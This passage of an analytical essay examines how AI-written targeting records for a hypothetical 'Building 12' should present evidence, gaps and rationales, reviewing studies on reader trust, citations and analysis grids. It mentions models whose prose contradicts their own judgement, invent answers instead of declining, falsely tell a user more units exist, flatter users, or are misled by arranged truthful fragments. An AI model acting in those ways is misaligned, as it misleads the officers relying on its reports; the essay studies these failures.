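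The lesson for a rationale field is indirect but fairly strong. Developers avoid penalising hidden reasoning partly because they want it to stay informative, but they do train models to write final answers that people rate highly, and those answers include the rationale. If a staff fine-tuned a model on the rationales its reviewers liked best, the rationales might become more convincing without any change in how the model reaches its recommendations.

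Ordinary prose can also contradict the model's own judgement. When Zyskind asked GPT-6 Astra for a yes-or-no judgement, it correctly classified 98% of the 40 questions as unstudied. In its normal answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it.

Telling the models to state their judgement first raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63% across the six systems, which were all given the same papers. The gain was small because the sentences that followed still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind had software assemble the answer from a fixed template, with the model's separate judgement first and then its checks of the cited papers. This raised the share to 92%, and Astra's share in the original test to 95%.

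Some of that gain is automatic because the template copies the judgement into the answer, and AI models that read the new answers gave mixed results. The gain is still some of the best evidence for the Building 12 design. The safest rationale may be one that software builds from the finished rows and scores, because a model writing freely can change "not established" to "partly confirmed".

### How accurate rows can mislead

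All four tests check rows one at a time, so a table can pass every test and still mislead. If the search for Building 12 also found a 2019 base map that copied the 2014 entry and a 2023 briefing that copied the map, each row would be accurate, but all three would rest on the 2014 entry.

The evidence so far gives odds of 0.16 to 1 for military use. Suppose that a model treats each new document as an independent report that is four times as likely if the building is military:

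0.16 × 4 × 4 ≈ 2.6

That is a likelihood of 72%. The correct multiplier for a copy is 1, which leaves the likelihood at 14%. Other mistakes with accurate rows also have large effects:

| How the model uses the evidence | Likelihood of military use |
|---|---|
| Counts the map and the briefing as copies | 14% |
| Counts them as copies, but dates the observation to 2023 | 35% |
| Counts them as copies, but leaves out the school directory | 33% |
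| Counts them as copies, but leaves out the directory and the imagery | 66% |
| Counts them as two independent reports | 72% |

The 35% figure comes from allowing three years for a change of use instead of twelve. "2023" is the correct date for the briefing, but nobody looked at the building that year.

An "original source" column would expose the circular reporting, provided that software counts origins instead of rows. All three documents would then share one origin, "2014 imagery analysis". If nobody knows where the briefing got its information, the entry should be "origin unknown", and the row should add nothing to the likelihood until somebody finds out. A document can also be partly independent. If the briefing's author had checked new imagery in 2023, the briefing would deserve some weight of its own, even though its wording came from the map.

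Having more models read the same documents doesn't make the evidence independent. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful fragments about real events to suggest a rumour that no fragment established. Twelve of 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted or when another model reviewed their reports.

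In one example, the fragments placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported the officer's death. A model concluded that the officer was the first victim, although the fragments didn't give the order of deaths. A model could make the same mistake with the informant report by concluding that the crates went to Building 12.

Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion. Giving the models the monitor's result improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. For Building 12, such a monitor would flag the mistaken conclusion about the crates, but it would also flag the reasonable conclusion that the building may be a school, which depends on combining the fence, the entrance and the directory. A flag should therefore make the model state the assumption that connects the rows, rather than automatically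 reject the conclusion.

Omitted evidence is harder to find because there is no row to inspect. A staff could measure omissions by taking a set of old cases, adding to each a document that contradicts the expected answer, and counting how often the table includes that document. Some of these documents should contradict the answer only by implication, like the new fence, since a model is less likely to miss one that states "this building is a school".

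### Can models tell what is missing?

A gap entry depends on the model recognising that it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a related ability with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

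These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean 236 wrong answers and a rate of 4% would mean 16. That is still a very large difference for a staff that can choose between OpenAI's and Google's models. The rate doesn't show how often a model declines a question it could have answered, and answering questions about general facts differs from answering questions about a set of documents.

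Models also vary widely in how often they decline to answer from documents. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models the same passages and told them to write "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient. The models did so for between 15% and 52% of questions, so at least some must have declined far too rarely or far too often. In the earlier tests with forms, several models invented an answer even when the form let them decline.

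Zyskind's results suggest that frontier models often detect a gap but describe it badly. When a paper did answer the question, 88% to 100% of the six systems' normal answers stated this plainly. Hedges were mainly about what was missing, and appeared mostly when a closely related paper was available. Replacing that paper with one that shared only the topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

The school directory is the same kind of near miss, so a general request to "discuss limitations" may produce a vague remark about the address. A separate question, such as "Do these sources establish who uses Building 12 today, yes or no?", should work better. Software would then copy the answer into the gap field.

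### Gaps that could change the decision

A model can fill in a gap field with "Further intelligence would increase confidence," which is true of nearly every building. A useful entry names a check and at least one result that would change the recommendation.

Suppose that the staff removes a building from the list when the likelihood of military use is below 1%, sends it to the next stage of review above 90%, and holds it otherwise. With more invented rates, the gaps for Building 12 compare like this:

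| Gap entry | If the result points to civilian use | If it points to military use | Could it end the hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the street entrance on weekdays? | 0.3% (children arriving) | 94% (soldiers and military vehicles) | Yes, either way |
| What is the school's exact address? | 0.5% (Building 12) | 33% (elsewhere on the street) | Yes, if it matches |
| Which building did the informant mean? | 14% (the other one) | 24% (Building 12) | No |
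| "Further intelligence would increase confidence" | No result named | No result named | Nobody can tell |

Somebody could probably answer the specific question about the informant, but neither answer would end the hold. Schools receive crates too, so even a confirmed location would make military use only slightly more likely. The staff should keep that gap in the record and spend its time on the photograph and the address. Different rates could change these priorities, so the model should state what each result would mean.

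A staff could test gap entries by taking solved cases, removing the document that settled each one, and checking whether the model lists that kind of information as a gap. The test should include cases with nothing removed, because otherwise a model that lists ten gaps for every building would score well. A quicker check for boilerplate is to swap the gap lists of two buildings. If an analyst who knows both cases can't tell which list belongs to which building, the entries won't help anyone decide what to check.

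## Does the prose still dominate readers' attention?

Accurate rows and specific gap entries help only if readers use them. Suppose that a staff gets the correct evidence table for Building 12, but with the fluent paragraph above it instead of the short rationale. The paragraph recommends the building for the target list, while the table points to civilian use. To find out whether a reader follows the paragraph or the table, a researcher could measure four things:

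| | Question about Building 12 | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Did the reader look at the row for the school directory? | Eye tracking, clicks, hovering with the mouse |
| Remembering | An hour later, does the reader still know that the military entry dates from 2014? | Recall tests |
| Believing | How likely does the reader think military use is? | Probability estimates, trust ratings |
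| Deciding | Does the building go on the list? | Choices, edits, actions in a simulation |

An officer's decision can differ from what the officer believes. An officer may look at the school directory, believe that the building is probably a school, and still leave it on the target list because nobody has time to check.

No published study appears to have tested whether prose dominates readers' attention in a targeting template. The studies below don't compare prose, a table and a score within one AI output, so they can't show directly that prose dominates. None reports testing what readers remembered, which matters because a commander may hear about a target from an officer who read the page hours earlier.

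Most of the participants were members of the public, students or scientists reading a chatbot's answers. Military staff have more training and far higher stakes, which should make them check more, but they may have much less time. The effects on belief probably apply to military staff better than the click rates do, because a template shows each source's main observation without a click.

### Where readers look

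*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) analyses how people's eyes and mouse pointers moved while they read model answers. On average, people gave the early part of an answer more attention than the rest. When two answers appeared side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer. In the left-hand answer, their gaze settled near the top middle, around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. The layout therefore influenced where people looked, regardless of the text's content.

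Readers who look mostly at the rationale may do so only because it usually appears above the table, which makes it hard to attribute their attention to the prose itself. A fair test would put the table first for half of the readers.

The eye-tracking study closest to military work is *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), from I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, as they protected a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Participants faced either 5 or 14 threats, with or without a language-model assistant that suggested the next step in text and answered questions.

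The participants spent about 20% of their viewing time on the assistant. With 14 threats, the averages were:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the map and event messages | 479 seconds | 377 seconds |
| Time looking at the assistant | Inactive | 92 seconds |
| Threats investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 42% | 41% |

Participants spent 102 fewer seconds looking at the map and messages, and spent most of that time looking at the assistant instead. They also investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats. Price and colleagues think the assistant distracted participants, which fits both figures. When there were five threats, the share they investigated fell from 100% to 96%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

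The study measured how long participants looked at the assistant, how much they trusted it and how they acted, and these measures did not change together. When the number of threats rose, the average trust rating fell from 70 to 52.5, but the time participants spent looking at the assistant did not change significantly. They mostly watched the text without questioning it, and asked a substantial question only about once per round.

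Price and colleagues partly blame the dense text, which readers had to read a full sentence at a time. That is plausible, but they did not test another format, and a table in the same window might have taken just as long to read. None of the ten participants had military experience, the interface was a prototype, and the threats were simple enough to handle without help. The study is most useful as a warning that any added text, including an evidence table, takes time away from the imagery and the map.

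### Do people open the sources?

Several studies have counted how often readers go from an AI answer to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, observed 12 undergraduates using nine AI assistants. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed the largest dataset, 258,935 queries to Asta, a pair of research tools from the Allen Institute for AI.

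| Study | Readers | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | The public, using Google | Clicking a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Online participants | Hovering over a citation to see its web address | 10% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students evaluating the answers' accuracy | Hovering over or clicking a reference | About 22% and 12% on ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
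| Haddad and colleagues | Users of Asta's question-answering tool | Clicking through to a cited paper | 4% to 6% of reports |

All the rates are low, but they don't measure the same thing. Many Google searches need no checking. The students' rates are more worrying because their task was to evaluate whether the answers were accurate. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were poor. But there were only 12 students, and a mouse log misses anyone who reads a reference without using the mouse.

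Clicks are also hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, and their participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. In Asta's logs, clicks look more like a sign of satisfaction. Reports that a language model rated high-quality drew clicks 5.5% of the time, against 3.8% for low-quality ones, and users who clicked were more likely to come back. A staff could not tell from clicks alone whether an officer had doubted an evidence row or found it interesting.

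Showing evidence on the page may even reduce clicks through to the sources. Asta's paper-finding tool lists papers with a short summary of why each is relevant, which is fairly close to an evidence table. Between a user's first and fourth query, clicks through to the papers fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues think the list gave users enough context. If officers treat evidence rows the same way, they will read "primary school on the same street" without opening the directory, so they won't catch a row that the model copied wrongly. Officers who opened a tenth of the sources at random would find only about 12 of the 120 copying errors in the earlier example.

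Other parts of the same dataset suggest that readers don't simply follow the prose. Asta's question-answering tool writes reports in expandable sections, each with a one-sentence summary. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened the section after it more often than any other. Clicks on the evidence behind a statement rose by 27% between the first query and the fourth. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10% would become about 13%, and some of it could be selection if people who already liked to check evidence were more likely to keep using Asta. Still, it is some of the best evidence that people with a professional interest in the sources look at them, and do so more with practice.

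### Does a citation raise trust just by being there?

Ding and colleagues tested this by giving each participant answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations that the software had picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Ding and colleagues report that people gave answers higher trust ratings when the answers included citations, even random ones, although answers with relevant citations were rated higher still. Five citations did no better than one. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes another user study in which people also found cited answers significantly more trustworthy than uncited ones.

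The effect is real but probably small. From the published statistics, the number of citations explains about 0.7% of the variation in trust ratings:

2 × 10.23 / (2 × 10.23 + 3,037) ≈ 0.007

Answers without citations averaged 7.73 out of 10, which left little room for improvement. The test also appears to treat about 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

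The lower trust in random citations is hard to explain, because participants usually had no way to tell them from relevant ones. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it, which they did for one answer in ten. However, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once, and perhaps those who found an irrelevant page became warier of every later answer. If so, an officer who catches one bad row may distrust the rest of the table, including its good rows.

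Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when participants had checked the citations, which was not significantly different from answers with no citations. Checking therefore seems to remove the undeserved gain. But the experiment did not assign anyone to check, so the people who did may already have been suspicious.

Showing readers the source text doesn't prevent overconfidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared readers who judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. Readers' confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Passages made them more confident than explanations did, whether they were right or wrong, so in this study the sources produced more unwarranted confidence than the model's prose. Readers who took longer were hardly more accurate (a correlation of 0.10).

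An evidence table under the fluent paragraph about Building 12 could therefore make that paragraph more convincing to readers who see that the table lists four sources but don't read them. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

The best evidence that prose influences readers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study measured belief by showing participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, then asking them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

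In the main comparison, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths:

| Explanation | Median length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 64 to 115 words, depending on the model | A statement of how sure the model is, with full reasons |
| Short | 24 to 34 words | The same kind of statement, with brief reasons |
| Uncertainty only | 9 words | "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", or similar |

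Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements, both close to chance. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data fit "no difference" about four times as well as a difference.

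The experiment doesn't separate the number of words from the number of reasons, since long explanations contained more of both. Perhaps readers reasonably give some credit to an answer supported by several reasons, but a model can produce several reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

The fluent paragraph about Building 12 has 55 words, and the rationale in the template has 37. Both fall between the median lengths of the short and long explanations, so the difference in length alone would probably have a modest effect. A 150-word rationale would be a bigger concern, especially if each added reason rests on the same 2014 entry.

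Participants also knew little that they could check the explanations against. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. An analyst who knows the compound should do better, but one who has 14 seconds for each target is in much the same position as the participants.

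### When a label outweighs the text

However, each explanation in the same experiment opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and this phrase strongly affected readers' confidence for every model and type of question. A few opening words of doubt could lower confidence even when a long explanation followed. Their position may partly explain this effect, as the eye-tracking results would suggest.

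To estimate what would happen if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the two agreed. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Doubting an answer doesn't help much in a quiz if you have no better one to give. The same doubt could be more useful to a targeting officer, who can choose to hold and verify if there is time.

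The National War College experiment showed that national security officials also respond to numbers. But the participants read short cases with no long argument competing with the number, so the experiment doesn't show that a likelihood field would influence readers more than a persuasive rationale.

Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in Seoul in which six adults saw quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half came with a source unrelated to the question. Participants could click "View Source" before accepting or rejecting each answer, so the pilot measured both whether they checked the source and whether they accepted the answer.

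In a study by Sohn and colleagues, participants opened the source in 70% of trials with a warning and 30% of trials without one. After checking, they accepted 58% of the answers that matched the source and 16% of those that didn't. The researchers conclude that the warning prompted participants to check the source, and that what participants found there then guided their decisions.

The checking rates are encouraging, but the acceptance figures seem inconsistent. In the 120 trials with mismatched sources, participants accepted about 55% of the answers, or 66. They checked 64 answers and accepted only about 10 of those, so they must have accepted nearly all of the 56 they didn't check. With matching sources, the same calculation gives only about 62% acceptance of unchecked answers. People who hadn't opened a source couldn't know whether it matched, so the two rates should be similar.

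The pilot also doesn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, although half of the answers were wrong by design. An answer can be correct even if its source is irrelevant, so we don't know whether participants ended up with more correct answers. The pilot had only six participants, so it does little more than justify a larger study.

A much larger experiment found weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each group saw the response with a confidence label, a percentage, another confidence display, a source label, sources with matching language, or no indicator. Both confidence and source indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct.

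First impressions may matter more in targeting than they did in this experiment, because a commander usually decides on a recommendation before learning whether it was correct. The medical responses may be the closest comparison for high stakes. People were sceptical of them whichever indicator they saw, which suggests that readers are already somewhat cautious when an error could hurt somebody.

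Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what "confidence" on a chatbot's answer means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so they didn't need to. An officer could read a likelihood of 0.85 on a target record the same way, and would then be less likely to do the checking that the evidence table is supposed to make easier.

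### PaperTrail

PaperTrail is closer to the Building 12 template than any other system here. It breaks both a model's answer and the source papers into claims and shows the evidence beside them. It also marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (*PaperTrail*, 2026) tested it with researchers and engineers at NASA.

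Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words. One compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and plain citations for the other, in random order. The plain version also displayed the exact source text when somebody clicked a citation, so the comparison was between two ways of showing evidence. The results for 26 people were:

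| | Plain citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by about half a point but did not significantly change how much of the draft people kept. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. They had asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and more than half mentioned time as a constraint. The software was also slow. One participant reported relying on the AI more and checking less because time was short. This may be the study's most useful finding for targeting, where people would have much less time to read an evidence table.

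The result for reliance is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers measured it:

Reliance = 1 − (word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text / number of words in the longer version)

The reliance score counts edits, whether or not they correct an error. If a draft contains 150 words after the software removes common ones such as "the", changing one word, which in a target recommendation might be "military", lowers reliance only from 1 to 0.993. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people fix a few important mistakes without visibly changing the score. Lower trust is also not an improvement in itself, and nobody scored the final texts for accuracy.

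The sample probably also makes the participants look more careful than typical users. Of the 38 people who finished, the researchers excluded 12 for invalid data, including some who spent under ten minutes on each task without using the system's features. This is a sensible way to remove careless responses, but it may also remove some of the people who relied on the draft most. The remaining participants clicked on evidence about eight to twelve times per task, so the experts who took part seriously did look at the sources.

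### Accounts from wargames

The evidence on military staffs is mostly anecdotal. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay."

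Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one sees, and say the team nearly lost the game because of it. As in the PaperTrail study, knowing about a problem did not immediately change what people did. But the account covers one team and one remark, and no comparison team received the same plan from a human planner or in another format. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue against giving AI a larger role in military planning, and they acknowledge that their wargame evidence is anecdotal. It can show that trained officers sometimes defer to a flawed AI plan, but not how often they do or whether the prose was the cause.

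Another exercise in the same article gives partly contrary evidence. Army strategists in training proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final policy was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt its text. But both they and the model left Taiwan out of their analysis. Readers cannot pay attention to a consideration that is missing from both the prose and the table, and the instructor noticed the omission only because earlier classes had usually raised Taiwan.

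### Reading a rationale and arguing with a model

Model-written argument can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is important because it measures behavior, not only stated beliefs.

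A 37-word rationale gives a model much less opportunity to persuade than a conversation does. In a conversation, the model can answer a person's objections and try another argument if the first one fails, but a rationale is the same for every reader. Persuading somebody to give money is also a different task from convincing an officer about the use of a building. The officer may have no prior opinion, so a weaker argument could be enough, but the officer also has a table that may contradict the rationale. The threefold advantage over canvassers therefore can't be used to estimate how strongly a rationale would influence a targeting staff.

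The difference shrinks if officers can question the model. Maven already offers interactive assistants, and an officer who reads "Hold and verify" might ask, "Couldn't the new fence just be better security?" A model that tends to agree with its users could supply the argument that the template had kept out of the rationale. Something similar happened in the site-protection simulation by Price and colleagues. The assistant's instructions listed one unit of each type, but when a participant asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes. A schema can control the fields a model fills in, but this answer came in a chat window, where no schema applied.

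## Which layouts and review procedures make readers use the evidence?

Designers can't control what an officer asks in a chat window, but they can control what comes first on the page and what the officer must do before approving a target. Five changes to the template might make readers use the evidence more:

| Change | What it would mean for Building 12 | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Table before prose | The four evidence rows appear above the rationale | Readers look most at the top of a page |
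| Rationale hidden at first | The officer records a likelihood from the rows, then sees the model's | The model's argument can't shape the first estimate |
| Each sentence tied to a row | Selecting "a school may occupy it" opens row 4 at the exact passage | Checking takes seconds |
| Contradictions highlighted | A mark shows that rows 1 and 2 point in opposite directions | Nobody has to notice the conflict unaided |
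| Evidence for and against, with no recommendation | Two lists replace "hold and verify" | There is no conclusion to accept |

No published study appears to have compared these changes on targeting records. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, intelligence analysis and experiments with AI advice.

### Summary tables in medicine

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, publishes long reports that combine the results of many trials. A summary-of-findings table reduces such a report to one row per outcome, with the size of the treatment's effect and a rating of how certain the evidence is. These two columns roughly correspond to the template's likelihood and confidence fields.

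Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010), in *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, gave 33 people who worked for Cochrane a review of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots. Chance decided who got a version with a table:

| | Without the table (18 people) | With the table (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk without stockings | 44% | 93% |
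| Correct risk with stockings | 11% | 87% |
| Average times to find key results | 4.0 and 2.8 minutes | 1.5 and 1.3 minutes |

The trial was small, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance. For the risk with stockings, the Wilson intervals are 62% to 96% with the table and 3% to 33% without it. The table helped even though it came after the prose abstract. The trial didn't test whether it would have helped more at the top.

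An earlier version of the table made readers feel better informed than they were. In a first trial with 72 people, 68% of readers with the table said the main results were easy to find, compared with 40% without it. But many people misread an entry of the form "9 fewer per 1,000", so the team replaced it with the risk itself. Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that user satisfaction can be misleading if it is the only measure. *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues, 2010) reports that readers in separate user tests were often confused about what the numbers referred to. A bare "0.15" on a target record could cause the same confusion, so the label should be "likelihood of military use today".

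Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, compared two table designs with 290 people who used medical reviews. On five of seven questions, the designs were within seven percentage points of each other. The other two differed enormously:

| Question | Older design | Newer design |
|---|---|---|
| How many fewer young children will have diarrhoea if they take probiotics? | 35% correct | 98% correct |
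| Which statement best represents the results on side effects? | 26% correct | 88% correct |

The older table gave 223 cases per 1,000 without probiotics and 89 with them, so readers had to subtract to find the difference. The newer table printed it. Although most of these readers had some training in research methods, about two-thirds of those with the older table got the difference wrong. A template should therefore print "12 years old" beside "2014" so that officers don't have to do the subtraction themselves.

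For the second question, the newer table had a "what happens" column, which gave the effect and its certainty in one short sentence. The entry for side effects was "There may be little or no difference in adverse events". This result favours prose, provided that each sentence is short, has a standard form and stands beside the numbers it explains. For Building 12, the equivalent might be "Probably no longer military; nobody has confirmed who uses it."

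The trial changed eight features at once, so the new column may not explain all of the improvement, and readers may only have matched its wording to one of the answers. The trial also assigned people in equal proportions, yet a split at least as uneven as its 122 to 168 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That imbalance is unlikely to explain differences of about 60 points, though. *Improving grading of recommendations assessment, development, and evaluation evidence tables part 4* (2023), a later trial whose participants included policymakers, also found better understanding with a new format.

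All of these trials tested whether readers could find and interpret what a table contained, not whether they made better decisions. People who know the method also prepare Cochrane's tables carefully, whereas a model can fill in an evidence table in seconds and copy the wrong street into it, in which case a clear layout would help officers find the wrong answer faster. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI reveal little about time-constrained, high-pressure, hierarchical settings such as military operations, and a workshop for health professionals is even less like those settings.

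### Does a grid improve reasoning?

Working out what a fact implies is harder than finding it in a table. To help with this, intelligence services use a grid called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each item fits each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief.

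For Building 12, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Military storage | School | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in 2014 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| New fence and street entrance | Does not fit | Fits | Neutral |
| Crates at "the store by the wall" | Fits | Fits | Neutral |
| Primary school on the same street | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

The table improves on the fluent paragraph. It shows no evidence against "school" and two items against "military storage." The 2014 entry fits every column, because buildings change use, so it doesn't help choose between them.

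But the matrix also leaves out the starting odds. In the earlier calculation, a 12-year-old entry gave odds of 1.9 to 1 for military use, and the two clues reduced the likelihood to 14%. If the entry were one year old, the starting odds would be about 12 to 1, and the same clues would reduce the likelihood to 49%. An analyst could fill in the matrix the same way in both cases. Dhami (2019) notes more generally that ACH diverges from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these calculations, when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

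The matrix also treats each row as a separate piece of evidence, so someone who gave the fence and the street entrance a row each would count one building project twice.

Official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), although researchers had tested it very little. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with analysts from the same cohort who used no set technique. Both groups estimated probabilities in a task with known correct answers. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they conformed less closely to rules such as adding up to 100%.

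In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) then examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment had used the information. Those with ACH were less likely to use relevant base rates, as the Building 12 matrix would suggest. Both papers draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent failures of ACH.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) describes a separate experiment that is closer to a graded evidence table, because people received evidence that varied in source reliability and information credibility. ACH again did not make their probability judgments more coherent.

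The orientation of the grid may also matter. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual ACH layout with a paragraph of text and with a grid that had the hypotheses in rows. Only the grid with hypotheses in rows reduced confirmation bias. Perhaps a hypothesis is easier to judge when all the evidence about it is on one line. If so, the Building 12 table, which has one row per source, may be good for checking sources but poor for comparing explanations.

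In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, correcting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 after the analysts had finished, then averaging across analysts, improved accuracy considerably more than the matrix did. For example, if an analyst gives military use 0.3 and civilian use 0.9, the smallest correction that makes them add up to 1 gives 0.2 and 0.8. Software can do these calculations instantly, but the method needs several people to judge the same target, ideally without seeing each other's answers.

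These experiments tested people who filled in a grid themselves, which is a different task from an officer's review of a finished one. ACH might still remind a staff to consider "school" as a hypothesis. But the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that the grid format alone improves reasoning.

### Leaving out the recommendation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes "Evaluative AI", Tim Miller's 2023 proposal that a system give evidence for and against each possible outcome without making a recommendation. The reader then has to reach a conclusion.

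For Building 12, the list supporting military use would hold the 2014 entry and perhaps the informant's report, and the list against it would hold the imagery and the school directory. A reader who counted items would see a tie, although the odds calculated earlier are about six to one against military use. The lists would need dates and some indication of each item's weight, but a model that supplies the weights is largely making the recommendation again.

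Withholding an answer doesn't necessarily keep people from relying on a wrong one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. A complete solution may give readers more to check, which would favour keeping the recommendation on a target record and controlling when the officer sees it.

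### Recording a judgement first

"Cognitive forcing" procedures interrupt the automatic acceptance of an answer. In the version most relevant here, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Medicine and aviation used related methods long before language models, such as checklists and rules requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

An officer reviewing Building 12 would see the evidence rows, enter a likelihood and a decision, and only then open the model's recommendation and rationale. An officer who then changed their mind would have to give a short reason. This order prevents the model's recommendation from influencing the officer's first judgment, as it seems to have done with the wargame team that accepted a flawed AI plan.

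The record would also let a staff measure how much the model's text influences people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, there is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

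If an officer starts at 0.70, sees the model's 0.15 and ends at 0.40, the officer has moved 0.30 of the 0.55 between the two figures, which gives a weight of about 0.55. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and 1 means the officer adopted its figure. Without a first estimate, a reviewer can't tell whether an officer already agreed with the model or deferred to it.

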